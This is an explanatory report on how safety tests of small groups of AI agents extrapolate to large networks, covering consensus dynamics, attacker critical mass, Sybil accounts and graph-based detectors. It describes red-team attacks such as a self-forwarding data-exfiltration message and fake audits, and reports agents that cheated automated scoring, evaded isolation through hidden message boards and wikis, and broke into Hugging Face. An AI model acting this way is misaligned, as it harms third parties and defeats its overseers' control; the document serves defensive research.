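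A flat curve can also be misleading. Most of the newer models in Anthropic's game-building experiment kept their acceptance rates high by keeping each agent to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high rate with substantial work on shared files. If agents stop affecting one another, adding more of them doesn't increase the number that interact, which is the N that matters here. A sweep should therefore measure interaction as well as failure.

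### Choosing the sizes

Sizes that grow by a constant factor, such as 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 and 300, cover a wide range with few tests. The test with one agent shows what happens without interaction. It also helps to test sizes on either side of any known limit, such as the number of messages that fit in an agent's prompt or the capacity of a shared service. In another Anthropic experiment, agents competing for limited computing capacity sent 2.4 million job requests in one run, and the system accepted 117. Tests that stayed below the system's capacity would not have revealed this problem.

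Reliably telling a 60% rate from a 72% rate takes about 240 runs at each group size. If the budget doesn't allow that, testing fewer sizes with more runs at each may be better, but two sizes are too few. The next table shows four curves fitted to the GPT-4o results for 3 agents (59.9%) and 10 agents (72.0%) and extended to larger groups.

| Curve through the first two results | 100 agents | 1,000 agents |
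|---|---|---|
| Straight line in N | 228% | 1,783% |
| Straight line in log N | 95% | 118% |
| Logistic curve in log N | 88% | 95% |
| Normal curve in √N | 98.5% | 100% |
| Flint and colleagues' simulations | 98.1% | 100% |

All four curves pass exactly through the first two results. Two of them eventually give impossible percentages. The other two are plausible, but at 100 agents one predicts that the less favoured word wins 12% of runs and the other predicts 1.5%. The normal curve does best here, and there is a reason to expect this, because random leads shrink in proportion to 1/√N. But only the result for 100 agents shows that it is the better choice.

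Results at a third group size can rule out a candidate curve, and results at a fourth can test the one that remains. Testers learn the most from the largest size they can run if they leave it out of the fit and record a prediction before running it. Where a surrogate is possible, they can check it against live groups at the sizes they can run and use it for the rest. Neither method rules out a change beyond the largest size tested, such as the one that left large Llama groups unable to agree.

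## Adding realistic network structure

The naming-game results so far come from well-mixed populations. Small safety tests do restrict who talks to whom, but five agents allow little variety. In a ring, each agent is linked to half of the others. The most uneven arrangement is a star, where the hub has only four times as many links as any other agent. A single attacker is already 20% of the group, so the test can't show whether 3% would be enough.

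In a large network, most pairs of agents are not linked, a few agents may have thousands of times as many links as a typical agent, and an attacker may be able to choose its position.

### How many links each agent has

An agent's degree is its number of links, and a network's degree distribution is the share of agents with each degree. In a random regular network, every agent has the same degree but random partners. With 10,000 agents and four links each, an agent is linked to only 0.04% of the others, but a message can cross the network in about ten steps, compared with 5,000 in a ring.

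In a heavy-tailed network, most agents have few links and a few have very many. The usual model is a power law, in which the share of agents with k links is proportional to k^(−γ). The exponent γ (gamma) sets how quickly agents become rarer as the number of links increases. Agents with twice as many links are about 6 times rarer when γ is 2.5 and 32 times rarer when γ is 5.

Moltbook, a forum launched in January 2026 on which AI agents post and people are only meant to read, shows how uneven a real network can be. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) counted a link whenever one agent commented on another's post or replied to its comment. In roughly the first week, 22,021 agents formed 209,504 one-way links, about 0.04% of those possible. The average agent had 19 links, the median agent had 5 and the most connected had 16,879. Agents also formed tight neighbourhoods,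 with a clustering coefficient of 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1. This coefficient measures how often two agents linked to the same agent are also linked to each other.

Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, counted only comments on posts and found that about 1% of links between agents were reciprocated. The busiest commenter commented on posts by 3,473 agents, while the most commented-on agent received comments from 423. Commenting requires no cooperation from other agents, so an attacker could become a hub like the busiest commenter just by being active.

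These figures are based on comments, so they omit agents that read without commenting. Price and colleagues could collect at most 100 comments per post, so they missed links to the most popular posts. People may also have operated some of the accounts. *MoltGraph* (2026), which covers 30 days of activity, fitted exponents between 1.95 and 2.83 but found that a pure power law described the data poorly. Calling Moltbook heavy-tailed is therefore safer than assigning it a particular γ.

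### Reaching agreement on a network

In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), Passaro, Flint and colleagues tested how much such structure matters. They ran the two-word naming game on four topologies with 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 100,000 agents, using Flint and colleagues' surrogate policies for GPT-4o, Llama, Phi-4 and Qwen. The table gives the topologies at 10,000 agents.

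| Topology | Links per agent | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed | 9,999 | 9,999 |
| Heavy-tailed (γ = 2.5) | 4 to 100, and half of agents have 4 or 5 | 8.6 |
| Nearly even (γ = 5) | 4 or more, and 84% of agents have 4 or 5 | 4.8 |
| Random regular | 4 | 4 |

At each step, the simulation picked a random link, and the agents at its two ends each chose a word. Passaro and colleagues considered a population to have reached agreement once the two agents chose the same word in more than 98% of recent encounters. They ran each combination of model, word pair and topology 1,000 times, or 300 times for populations of 100,000 agents.

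GPT-4o, Qwen and Phi-4 agents agreed fastest in the well-mixed population and slowest on the random regular network. With 10,000 Qwen agents, limiting each agent to four links slowed agreement by a factor of 1.3 to 12.2, depending on the word pair. With 16 links the factor was at most 1.8, and with 256 links there was almost no delay. Llama agents showed no consistent order, and for three word pairs their order was the reverse of the other models'.

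The topology also changed the outcome in a few cases. When GPT-4o agents chose between "she" and "he", "she" won 95% of well-mixed runs with 1,000 agents and every run with more. On the random regular network, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents, 95% with 10,000 and all of them with 100,000. A researcher who tested only well-mixed groups of increasing size would therefore have become more confident in the wrong prediction for this network. But 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement had the same usual winner on every topology.

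When Llama agents chose between "young" and "old", large well-mixed populations never agreed, as Flint and colleagues had found. But every population on the random regular and nearly even networks did agree, even with 100,000 agents. These networks made almost no difference for "more" and "less", the other pair on which large Llama groups had stayed mixed.

### Critical mass and the attacker's position

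Passaro and colleagues then started populations of 10,000 agents in full agreement and replaced some agents with a minority committed to the other word. They counted a minority as a critical mass if it overturned the convention in at least half of 200 runs. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had already found critical masses between 2% and 67% in well-mixed populations, depending on the model. An experiment with groups of people had found a critical mass of 25%.

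On a network, the position of the committed agents matters as well as their number. The next table gives medians over all four models and eleven word pairs, with each word in turn as the established one. The last column is an estimate from the degree distributions. Two agents take a turn in each encounter, and because the simulation picks links at random, an agent's share of turns is proportional to its number of links.

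| Topology | Position of committed agents | Critical mass | Estimated share of turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-tailed | Hubs | 2.6% | 16% |
| Heavy-tailed | Random | 16.0% | 16% |
| Heavy-tailed | Agents with the fewest links | 34.9% | 17% |
| Nearly even | Hubs | 6.4% | 13% |
| Nearly even | Random | 12.8% | 13% |
| Nearly even | Agents with the fewest links | 15.4% | 13% |

On the heavy-tailed network, an attacker needs about 260 agents if they are hubs, 1,600 if they are chosen at random, and almost 3,500 if they are at the network's edge. But the three attacks take nearly the same number of turns. This suggests that the critical mass depends on how often ordinary agents meet committed ones, which fits De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues' point that a few attackers who post often can replace many who don't.

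The match holds for the medians but not for every case. For Qwen and {wife, husband}, the estimated share of turns needed to overturn the weaker convention ranges from 19% when the committed agents have the fewest links to 29% when they are hubs. Still, attackers' expected share of interactions probably transfers better between networks than the share of agents they control. Moltbook's most connected agent held about 4% of all link ends in Li and colleagues' data, although its influence would have been smaller if few agents read its comments.

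### Why a well-mixed test can overstate robustness

Every agent in a well-mixed test has the same number of links, so the test can't show the danger at the hubs. For most models, it also overstates how many randomly placed attackers are needed. The next table gives the median critical mass with random placement. The "favoured" word is the one that usually wins in a well-mixed population.

| Model | Established word | Random regular | Nearly even | Heavy-tailed | Well-mixed |
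|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Favoured | 12.2% | 13.4% | 15.4% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | Other | 5.1% | 6.4% | 9.0% | 10.2% |
| Phi-4 | Favoured | 12.8% | 14.7% | 21.1% | 28.8% |
| Phi-4 | Other | 10.2% | 12.2% | 18.6% | 26.2% |
| Qwen QwQ-32B | Favoured | 42.2% | 37.8% | 37.1% | 43.5% |
| Qwen QwQ-32B | Other | 7.0% | 8.3% | 14.1% | 23.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Favoured | 30.7% | 28.2% | 25.6% | 23.7% |
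| Llama 3.1 70B | Other | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

For Phi-4, a well-mixed test would suggest that an attacker needs 2,880 of 10,000 agents to displace the favoured word, but 1,280 are enough on the random regular network. A likely reason, which Passaro and colleagues did not test, is that random placement gives some agents several committed neighbours. If 10% of agents are committed and everyone has four links, about 5% of agents have at least two committed neighbours. These agents hear the new word in at least half of their encounters, so they can switch early and help to persuade their other neighbours. In a well-mixed population, every agent hears the committed minority in only 10% of its encounters.

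Llama is the main exception. Its favoured words were hardest to displace on the random regular network and easiest in the well-mixed population. When the other word was established, topology had no significant effect, and between 1 and 32 committed agents out of 10,000 were enough to displace it for six of the nine word pairs tested. Two of Llama's conventions, "her" over "his" and "short" over "tall", collapsed without any committed agents.

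The critical mass needed to overturn a convention also varied far more between word pairs than between topologies. For Qwen and {gay, straight}, on the heavy-tailed network with random placement, overturning one convention took 99.2% of agents and overturning the opposite one took 1.3%. A critical mass reported for a network is therefore almost meaningless without the model, the choice agents face and the convention already in place.

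### Simple and complex contagion

In several small studies, dense graphs leaked more data or spread more errors than sparse ones. But for three of these four models, the densest possible network was usually the hardest to tip. One explanation is that the failures spread in different ways.

*Social Norm Diffusion in Societies* (2026) distinguishes simple contagion, which needs only one exposure, from complex contagion, which needs reinforcement from several contacts. AgentWorm's attack is close to simple contagion, so each extra link gives it another way to spread. Overturning a convention takes repeated pressure, and extra links to agents that still follow the convention dilute that pressure. Microsoft observed failures resembling both kinds among interacting agents. Worms passed from one agent to the next, and false claims set off a pile-on after an attacker used a trusted agent's reputation.

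Testers can measure the difference with one live agent by showing it the same claim from one, two, three or more neighbours. If one exposure succeeds 23% of the time, three independent exposures would succeed 54% of the time. A much higher measured rate means the exposures reinforce one another.

In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) made this kind of measurement with the small model Mistral 7B and four political posts. They told each agent how many of the accounts it followed supported a post, then asked whether the agent would share the post. For three of the posts, the agents' responses showed reinforcement, as in complex contagion. Agents shared these posts at most 23% of the time when one of three followed accounts had shared them, but nearly always when all three had.

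Agents passed on the fourth post, about gun rights, 82% of the time when one of three accounts had shared it, but at most 1% of the time when 2 of 10 had. In a test with three or four agents, this post would therefore have looked like simple contagion, but agents with ten contacts needed more support.

Baumann and Starnini also ran live cascades among 1,000 agents, and the results fit the explanation less well. The gun-rights post reached half of the agents from a starting group of about 3% when agents averaged two links, and from 6% when they averaged five, as dilution would predict. But the three posts that needed more reinforcement spread more easily on the denser network. This is probably because, under the simulation's rules, agents never took back a post they had shared and reconsidered each time another contact shared it, so more links gave them more chances to share it. In the naming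 game, agents that still use the old word can convert others back to it. Whether extra links protect a network may therefore depend on whether unaffected agents can reverse the change in others, as well as on whether a failure needs reinforcement.

The type of contagion also depends on the agent. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, gave the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model claims about the next day's temperature and varied how many of its ten peers had accepted them. Agents instructed to be credulous adopted a claim from a single peer, and agents instructed to be highly sceptical never did. Agents with more balanced instructions needed about 3 expert peers or 9.4 unreliable ones to adopt a plausible claim. An operator could therefore turn complex contagion into simple contagion by rewriting the system prompt.

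Banerjee and Moghaddas then placed 30 live agents on networks with the same average number of links. A claim near the tipping point reached 67% of agents on average when neighbours tended to be linked to one another (a clustering coefficient of 0.60) and 43% when links were mostly random (0.20). Moltbook's coefficient of 0.54 is closer to that of the more clustered networks. Large networks built from random links, such as those of Passaro and colleagues, have very little clustering, so claims that need reinforcement might spread further on a real platform than on those networks.

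None of these studies tested both a one-message attack and a change of convention with the same agents on the same networks, and Llama's results show that the explanation doesn't hold for every model. Still, the explanation is a reason not to use a ranking of topologies from a data-leak test to predict how easily attackers could shift a group's opinion, or vice versa.

The kind of contagion may also affect which agents most need protection. Many rankings of important agents use betweenness, the share of shortest paths that pass through an agent. In *MoltGraph*, the top 1% of agents accounted for 46% of betweenness but only 10–12% of links, so the two measures can pick out different agents. *Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion* (2025) warns that centrality measures designed for simple contagion often work poorly for complex contagion, which needs several parallel links to spread between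 groups. Passaro and colleagues' results support protecting the agents with the most links when the threat is a committed minority, but they did not test agents chosen for betweenness.

### Limits of the simulations

Passaro and colleagues used tables in place of live models, and Flint and colleagues had checked those tables against live agents only in well-mixed groups. The tables should still work on a network if agents see only their own recent encounters, because the prompt would be the same. Many real agents see more. For example, a platform may show each agent how many of its contacts support a post, and that count depends on the agent's degree, or number of contacts.

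Baumann and Starnini show how large the resulting error can be. Agents shared a post 20–94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of their 100 contacts had shared it, but at most 1% of the time when 2 of 10 had. A forecast that gave every agent the same average response to a given fraction of sharing contacts predicted that posts would spread widely on a heavy-tailed network from almost no initial sharers. Forecasts that used responses measured separately for each number of contacts predicted that 4–13% of agents would have to share a post initially for it to spread widely, and they closely matched the live cascades. These measurements took about two million queries per post because they covered agents with up to 155 contacts.

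Memory length can reverse the effect of topology. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026) reports 432 runs of the naming game with live Gemini 2.0 Flash agents, on eight networks of 16 agents, with ten possible words. Every agent had three links, so there were no hubs, but some networks had tight clusters and longer paths. The table shows the average number of encounters before the number of words in use settled.

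| Memory | Short paths, little clustering | Tight clusters or long paths |
|---|---|---|
| Last 2 encounters | 419 | 926 |
| Last 10 encounters | 615 | 190 |

With the longer memory, the clustered networks settled three times as fast, but on more than one word. At every memory length they kept more competing words than the other networks, and agents that bridged two clusters had the most trouble matching their partners. Passaro and colleagues used one memory length, five encounters, so their ranking of topologies may not hold for agents that remember more or fewer.

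A game with only two words also rules out some attacks. According to Passaro and colleagues, *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) shows that when there are more conventions, a group can be moved from one to another indirectly, which changes how difficult an attack is. A critical mass from a two-word game may therefore be wrong for a group with more options.

The simulated hubs were small compared with Moltbook's. No agent in the population of 10,000 was linked to more than 100 others, or 1% of the population, whereas Price and colleagues found an agent that had commented on posts by about a quarter of the agents in their network. The simulated hubs also remained hubs throughout each run. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found no stable set of central agents in Moltbook's daily interactions, so a list of hubs to protect may soon be out of date.

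## Allowing agents to join, leave and create their own links

The networks simulated by Passaro and colleagues had realistic hubs, but in the runs described so far, the same agents kept the same links throughout. In many deployed systems, agents start and stop as work arrives, create helpers and choose which agents to contact. A test with a fixed topology relies on at least five assumptions that can fail in such a system.

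| Assumption | How it can fail | Effect on a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The same agents take part throughout | Agents finish, crash or arrive late | The attackers' share changes although no agent behaves differently |
| Each account is a separate agent | One attacker registers many accounts | Agreement between accounts is weaker evidence than it seems |
| Each agent keeps the same contacts | Contacts change during the run | Agents contact the same partners less often, and lasting neighbourhoods disappear |
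| Links don't depend on what agents are doing | Agents look for contacts that suit their purpose | Fan-out can grow as an attack succeeds |
| The diagram shows every link | Agents find a channel nobody planned | A forecast of no spread can be completely wrong |

### Who counts as a member

Suppose 105 agents on a platform settle disputes by voting, and an attacker controls five of them, or about 5%. Byzantine fault tolerance, the classical guarantee for groups with malicious members, holds as long as fewer than a third of the members are malicious, so the platform seems safe by a wide margin. If the attacker then registers 50 more accounts, it controls 55 of 155 agents, or about 35%, and the guarantee no longer applies, even though the honest agents are no easier to fool.

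Security researchers call such accounts Sybil identities, meaning false identities run by a single attacker. The attacker in this example needed only 45 of the 50 new accounts to void the guarantee, because those bring the number of malicious members to 50, which is exactly a third of the total when there are 100 honest members. A majority would take 96 new accounts.

Yang and colleagues therefore consider a claim about the share of attackers a system can tolerate to be incomplete until the system defines who counts towards the population and how much trust new agents inherit. If the platform gave one vote to each verified owner, the 50 extra accounts would add no votes. If it lets agents create helpers that can vote, the result depends on which agents create them. The attacker again has 35% of the votes if only its five agents create ten helpers each, but its share stays at 5% if every agent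 creates ten.

The attackers' share can also rise because honest agents leave. If 90 of the 100 honest agents finish their work and shut down, the original five attackers make up a third of the 15 agents that remain. This could happen every evening on a platform where honest agents are short-lived and attackers are long-lived.

A critical mass measured in a closed group has the same weakness. In a well-mixed population of Phi-4 agents, displacing the favoured word typically took a committed minority of 28.8%. If agents can join freely, an attacker with 5% of the accounts could pass that threshold by adding more until it held 35%, but the new accounts help only if other agents interact with them. In the fixed networks, attackers' share of interactions predicted their influence better than their share of agents did, and it's probably also the better figure to track while membership changes.

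### Newcomers and copies

Turnover can slow an infection because, in the SIS model, replacing a compromised agent with a clean one has the same effect as recovery. The earlier example had ten contacts per cycle, a per-contact rate of 2% and a recovery rate of 5%, which made R equal to 4. If the operator also replaces a random 20% of agents each cycle, a compromised agent has a 76% chance (0.95 × 0.80) of remaining compromised for another cycle. R falls to 0.2/0.24, or 0.83, and the infection dies out.

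This works only if newcomers arrive clean and stay clean until another agent contacts them. Suppose that one newcomer in ten immediately reads an old file that compromises it. Newcomers then add compromised agents equal to 2% of the network in every cycle. With i as the compromised share, new and ended infections balance when

0.2 × i × (1 − i) − 0.24 × i + 0.02 = 0

which gives an i of 23%. R is still 0.83, but almost a quarter of the network stays compromised for as long as the file is there. An R below 1 therefore doesn't guarantee that an infection will disappear if newcomers can catch it from something other than an agent.

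A compromised agent can also spread the compromise by creating helpers, without contacting any existing agent. If each compromised agent creates three helpers, and each helper has a 90% chance of inheriting the harmful instructions, this adds 2.7 to R. The helpers also enlarge the network, so the infection doesn't slow down for lack of targets. Such a slowdown may have occurred among the 30 assistants in *Share-Borne AI Virus*.

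The rates in these calculations are invented, and few experiments exist that could supply measured ones. Yang and colleagues found less research on admitting agents or changing links and roles during a run than on fixed arrangements. They name one study, *When Child Inherits*, that considers what newly created agents inherit from the agent that created them. They also found much less work on recovery than on spread, especially where memories, files, permissions or created agents outlast the first compromise. In those cases, removing the first compromised agent may not solve the problem.

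### Reshuffling links at random

The evidence on changing links is better. As a control, Passaro and colleagues repeated some of their naming-game simulations, redrawing all the agents' partners at random before each encounter but keeping each agent's number of links the same. Any difference from the fixed network must therefore come from having lasting neighbours.

On the heavy-tailed network with 10,000 agents, 42 combinations of model and word pair reached agreement in every run, with or without reshuffling. Reshuffling made agreement faster in 31, made no difference in eight and slowed it in three. The median change was a 14% reduction in time, and results ranged from 55% faster to 27% slower. The ten combinations that were slowest on the fixed network improved most, with a 45% reduction. Passaro and colleagues suggest that agents that stay neighbours can settle on a word among themselves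 and keep using it while the rest of the network moves to the other one.

But when Llama agents chose between "young" and "old", they agreed in every run on the fixed random regular and nearly even networks, and never agreed when links were reshuffled, in 300 runs at each of four sizes from 1,000 to 100,000 agents. Agreement on this pair therefore depended on agents keeping the same neighbours. Reshuffling doesn't prevent agreement in general, since agents choosing between "White" and "African" still agreed every time.

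If every agent has the same number of links and those links are constantly reshuffled, each encounter is between two random agents, so the population is well-mixed. Testing well-mixed groups of different sizes may therefore be a better guide to a network whose links change very quickly than testing a fixed sparse network.

The same reasoning applies to critical mass, the share of agents needed to overturn a convention. Displacing Phi-4's favoured word took 12.8% of agents on the fixed random regular network. If links were constantly reshuffled, it should take 28.8%, the figure for a well-mixed population, so changing links would make the convention harder to overturn. For Llama's favoured words, reshuffling should lower the critical mass from 30.7% to 23.7%. These predictions follow from the mathematics, and Passaro and colleagues report no direct test of them in their main results.

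An attack that needs only one exposure would probably spread more easily when links change, because a compromised agent would make fewer contacts with partners it had already infected. Whether changing links make a network safer therefore depends on the kind of failure, as with extra links.

The control also leaves out much of what happens in a changing network. No agents join or leave, and each agent's number of links stays the same. The links change either before every encounter or never, while most real networks change at some rate in between. The largest omission is that the new links are random, whereas real agents may contact others for a reason. An agent that needs help looks for one that may have the answer, and an agent spreading an instruction may look for one that hasn't received it yet.

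### Agents that choose their own contacts

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes tests in which agents chose their own contacts. The researchers attacked a live internal platform with more than 100 agents, each acting for a person and running on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or a GPT-5-class model. A timer activated each agent every few minutes. The agents could post on a forum, vote on posts, send direct messages and trade goods, and had already been doing so for weeks when the tests began.

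The test of a self-spreading message involved only six agents. The researchers sent one of them a "relay game" that told it to retrieve private data, send the data back, choose another agent from the directory and forward the instructions. The message reached all six agents, returned to the first and kept circulating for more than 12 minutes, until the agents used up their allowed actions.

If each agent had chosen at random among the other five, the message would have reached all six without a repeat only 3.8% of the time (4/5 × 3/5 × 2/5 × 1/5). The agents may have avoided earlier recipients or worked through the directory in order. Either would make the message spread more efficiently than a random-contact model predicts, although a single run is weak evidence.

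The relay test gives little evidence of how fast an attack would spread among 100 agents. Each agent forwarded the message to only one other, so R could not exceed 1 and the message circulated without multiplying. Reaching 100 agents this way would take at least 99 handoffs, or about 510 if each agent chose the recipient at random. A message that made each agent contact two others could spread much faster.

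The other results come from the wider platform. In one test, the attacker manipulated an agent into posting a false accusation against another agent and nudged a few others to vote for the post and comment on it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents. The agent that posted it wrote 108 of them, so the other 41 averaged fewer than five each. Some agents invented supporting evidence, and one that objected received more downvotes than upvotes.

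Votes and comments made the post more visible, which brought it more readers and more comments. The number of readers therefore depended partly on the attack's success, and a test that fixes that number in advance would miss this feedback. The figure of 42 agents can't be used as an infection rate, however, because it includes agents that the attacker had prompted, and Microsoft Research doesn't report how many agents read the post without commenting.

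In another test, the attacker created three Sybil identities with official-sounding names, using only the standard registration process. Each one contacted the victim about the same invented audit and said the other two could confirm it. Many agents complied, though some refused. One victim summarised its private conversations with five other agents, and another added text from the attacker to its own system prompt.

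The attacker's three accounts made up less than 3% of a platform with more than 100 agents, but they were the only sources the victim was told to check. The attacker's share of the whole platform mattered far less than its share of the agents the victim consulted, which it could control by telling the victim whom to ask. An attacker can't do this in a test where the experimenters decide who reads whom.

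Extra accounts also weaken limits on activity. The platform imposed a 30-minute delay between posts. If the delay applies to each account separately, an attacker with five accounts can post 240 times a day and one with 55 can post 2,640 times.

The attacker could also create links between other agents. In a fourth test, it told one agent it was the "onboarding buddy" of a second agent and should ask about that agent's setup. The first agent wrote its own friendly questionnaire, obtained a medical schedule and other personal details over five messages, and passed them to the attacker. The two agents might never have talked otherwise, and the victim's message history would show only the first agent, not the attacker.

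A few agents also developed protective habits without being specifically instructed to. One began posting frequent warnings about suspicious content. Another wrote a statement of privacy principles that became a top post, and other agents later repeated its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. According to Microsoft Research, new agents adopted these norms before they encountered the attacks, so caution as well as harm can spread through a network with open membership.

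It is unknown how much these habits helped, because Microsoft Research gives no refusal rates and had no comparison group. The habits also complicate testing. If agents discuss one attack, that can change how they respond to the next, so the two attacks are not independent trials. A tester may therefore learn less from repeating an attack 60 times on a live platform than from running it once on each of 60 separate copies of a small group.

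### A network that nobody designed

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, intending to keep them isolated from one another. But about 1,200 of them began sharing an improvised message board, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' runs.

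The agents left notes for one another in a shared software service and later used exposed credentials and security flaws to enter Hugging Face's systems. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they were looking for a way to trick the automatic scoring.

Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted on the board, a doubling about every half hour. At that rate, about 2,800 agents would have posted after six hours, but only 76 had. Much of the later growth came when OpenAI launched further batches of agents on 10 and 11 July. The speed of growth thus depended heavily on when new agents arrived, which no one could have inferred from a per-contact rate.

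Agents also passed their work on before they left. About ten hours after the board began, its founder met a newly arrived agent that had the same task and much more of its budget left. The founder gave the newcomer its notes, and the newcomer became a leading coordinator. During its active periods, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work traceable to it, though the sample is small enough that the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 49%.

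The coordinator acted as a hub, though no diagram would have shown it as one, and its importance fell within days. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 20% of assignments on 9 July and about 5% by 11 July, when other agents were directing most of the attack. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped at once, probably because of an outside process. All eleven agents that the investigators ranked as the attack's most important coordinators were gone by early that day.

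Identity caused problems even without an outside attacker. On 13 July, one agent accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an unintended action. Some agents then began signing messages cryptographically. At least 19 posted public keys, and Wijk and colleagues counted 429 signed messages. A signature can show that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but not that two keys belong to different agents, so it doesn't protect against Sybil identities. At least one agent also acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

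Wijk and colleagues identified 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. More than 90% of them joined it, though some may have taken part only briefly. The participation rate rose rapidly from about 20% after one agent confirmed that an early step worked.

The 90% figure describes agents that had already joined an unauthorised board, mostly to find ways of cheating, and that saw many messages about the attack, so it is not a per-contact rate for agents in general. The 1,200 agents on the board were at most about 6% of those launched. Nobody knows how many of the rest would have joined the attack if they had found the board.

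OpenAI's agents had formed similar networks before. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that the company admitted its agents had used public wikis as message boards. Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) reports that agents made more than 15,000 edits to one little-used German wiki in about two months. When moderators began deleting pages, an agent directed the others to a backup page. Some agents posted answers that others used when they later received the same questions, so the wiki also linked agents across rounds of testing.

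The number of agents that took part is unclear. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* mentions 3,700 distinct names, but the agents chose their own names, and one agent could have used several. The researchers who found the posts saw only what the agents had left in public, according to Xinhua's *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026). Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers have since found more sites.

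### What a test with no links would have predicted

OpenAI had intended the July agents to have no links. A test that fixed this topology would have measured each agent's behaviour in a sealed environment. It could have provided a useful warning by showing how often a single agent tries to cheat or get around restrictions. But with a fan-out of zero, its forecast for spread would have been R = 0, however easily one agent could influence another.

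A small test might still have produced the wrong forecast even with the shared services left in place. At least two agents started boards independently in July. Two founders among 20,000 agents would be a rate of one in 10,000, and a test with 300 agents would have a 3% chance of including at least one. If none of the 300 started a board, the 95% upper bound on the rate would be about 1%, which still allows 200 founders among 20,000 agents. A single founder can be enough, since other agents only need to find the board.

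Even a test that included a founder could look harmless if every agent ran alone. A note that no other agent reads has no effect, and the tester might mistake it for a stray file. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent in a training run left such a note on 12 May, asking others for a missing file. Other agents began discovering similar notes the next day, and over time the notes became a message board.

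Clearing the channel didn't prevent a new network. On 6 July, after agents had compromised the shared service, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy, which erased the old messages. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next afternoon newly launched agents were communicating through the service again. An epidemic model that started with no infected agents and no contaminated files would have predicted no infection. But the tendency to look for other agents may have been in the agents' underlying AI model, so every new agent would have had it.

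A more informative small test would run several agents at once with the same shared services as the real system, and check whether anything one agent writes reaches another. It should include impossible tasks, because the agents that looked for ways to cheat in July had usually been given one. By one estimate, 30–40% of the tasks in that test were impossible. With only solvable tasks, the agents would have had much less reason to look for help.

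### What an incident without a control group can show

The July 2026 incident showed that agents can form a network even when their designers intended to keep them separate, and that such a network can grow large. It doesn't show how often this happens, because there is no count of comparable tests in which no network formed. Wijk and colleagues mention reports of improvised boards among other companies' agents, so the behaviour is probably not unique to OpenAI's models, but these reports don't establish how common it is.

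It's also hard to say how much communication contributed to the attack, because there was no comparison run in which the agents could not communicate. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the same research model, and they had similar tasks, so some might have attacked Hugging Face on their own. But participation rose suddenly after one agent shared a working method, which is good evidence that messages mattered. Wijk and colleagues also judge that the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

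Training is another possible cause. OpenAI says the research model was trained while an earlier, unintended message board existed, so the agents may have learned to look for one another before the July test. If so, the same number of agents running on a model without that history might have formed a smaller network, or none.

The mass exit on 12 July is weak evidence that removing the coordinators, who were the network's hubs, would have been enough to stop the attack. Activity fell when the coordinators disappeared, but many ordinary agents disappeared at the same moment, and the attack had produced little that helped with the scoring. Any of these could explain the fall.

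The evidence has limits. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, as Nolan points out, and could redact non-public information. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and the agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time. The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the shares of assignments, which depend on how software classified each message.

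To separate these causes, researchers would need to run the same model on the same tasks, with a shared channel open to some groups of agents and closed to others. OpenAI deactivated the research model after the incident and restricted access to it, so even its own researchers could not run that comparison during the investigation.

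## Testing whether a defence still works in a larger network

Most of the forecasts so far describe attacks and errors with no safeguard in place. The effect of a safeguard also has to be extrapolated, because researchers usually measure it in a group of about eight agents. Many safeguards for groups of agents are detectors that read all the messages, identify agents that look compromised and cut them off. Developers have tested some of these detectors on as many as 80 agents.

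### How a graph-based detector works

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, built a detector that several later ones use as their benchmark. It runs at the end of every round, in four steps:

1. A text-embedding model turns each agent's messages into a vector, a list of numbers, so that messages with similar meanings get similar vectors.
2. The software builds a graph in which each agent carries the vector for what it has written, and each link carries a vector for the messages sent along it.
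3. A graph neural network updates each agent's vector by combining it with those of the agents it reads. After several updates, a final formula turns the vector into a probability that the agent is compromised.
4. The software removes the outgoing links of every agent with a high probability, so no other agent reads it in the next round.

Wang and colleagues trained the network on conversations with the attackers labelled. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025) needed no such labels for *BlindGuard*. They trained it only on normal conversations, created artificial attackers by adding random noise to some agents' vectors, and scored each agent by how little it resembled the others. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes XG-Guard, which also scores individual words, because an attack may take up only a few words of an otherwise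 normal reply.

A graph neural network can run on a larger graph without retraining because it applies the same formula to every agent. The formula combines information from however many neighbours an agent has, and none of its trained weights is specific to a particular agent or group size.

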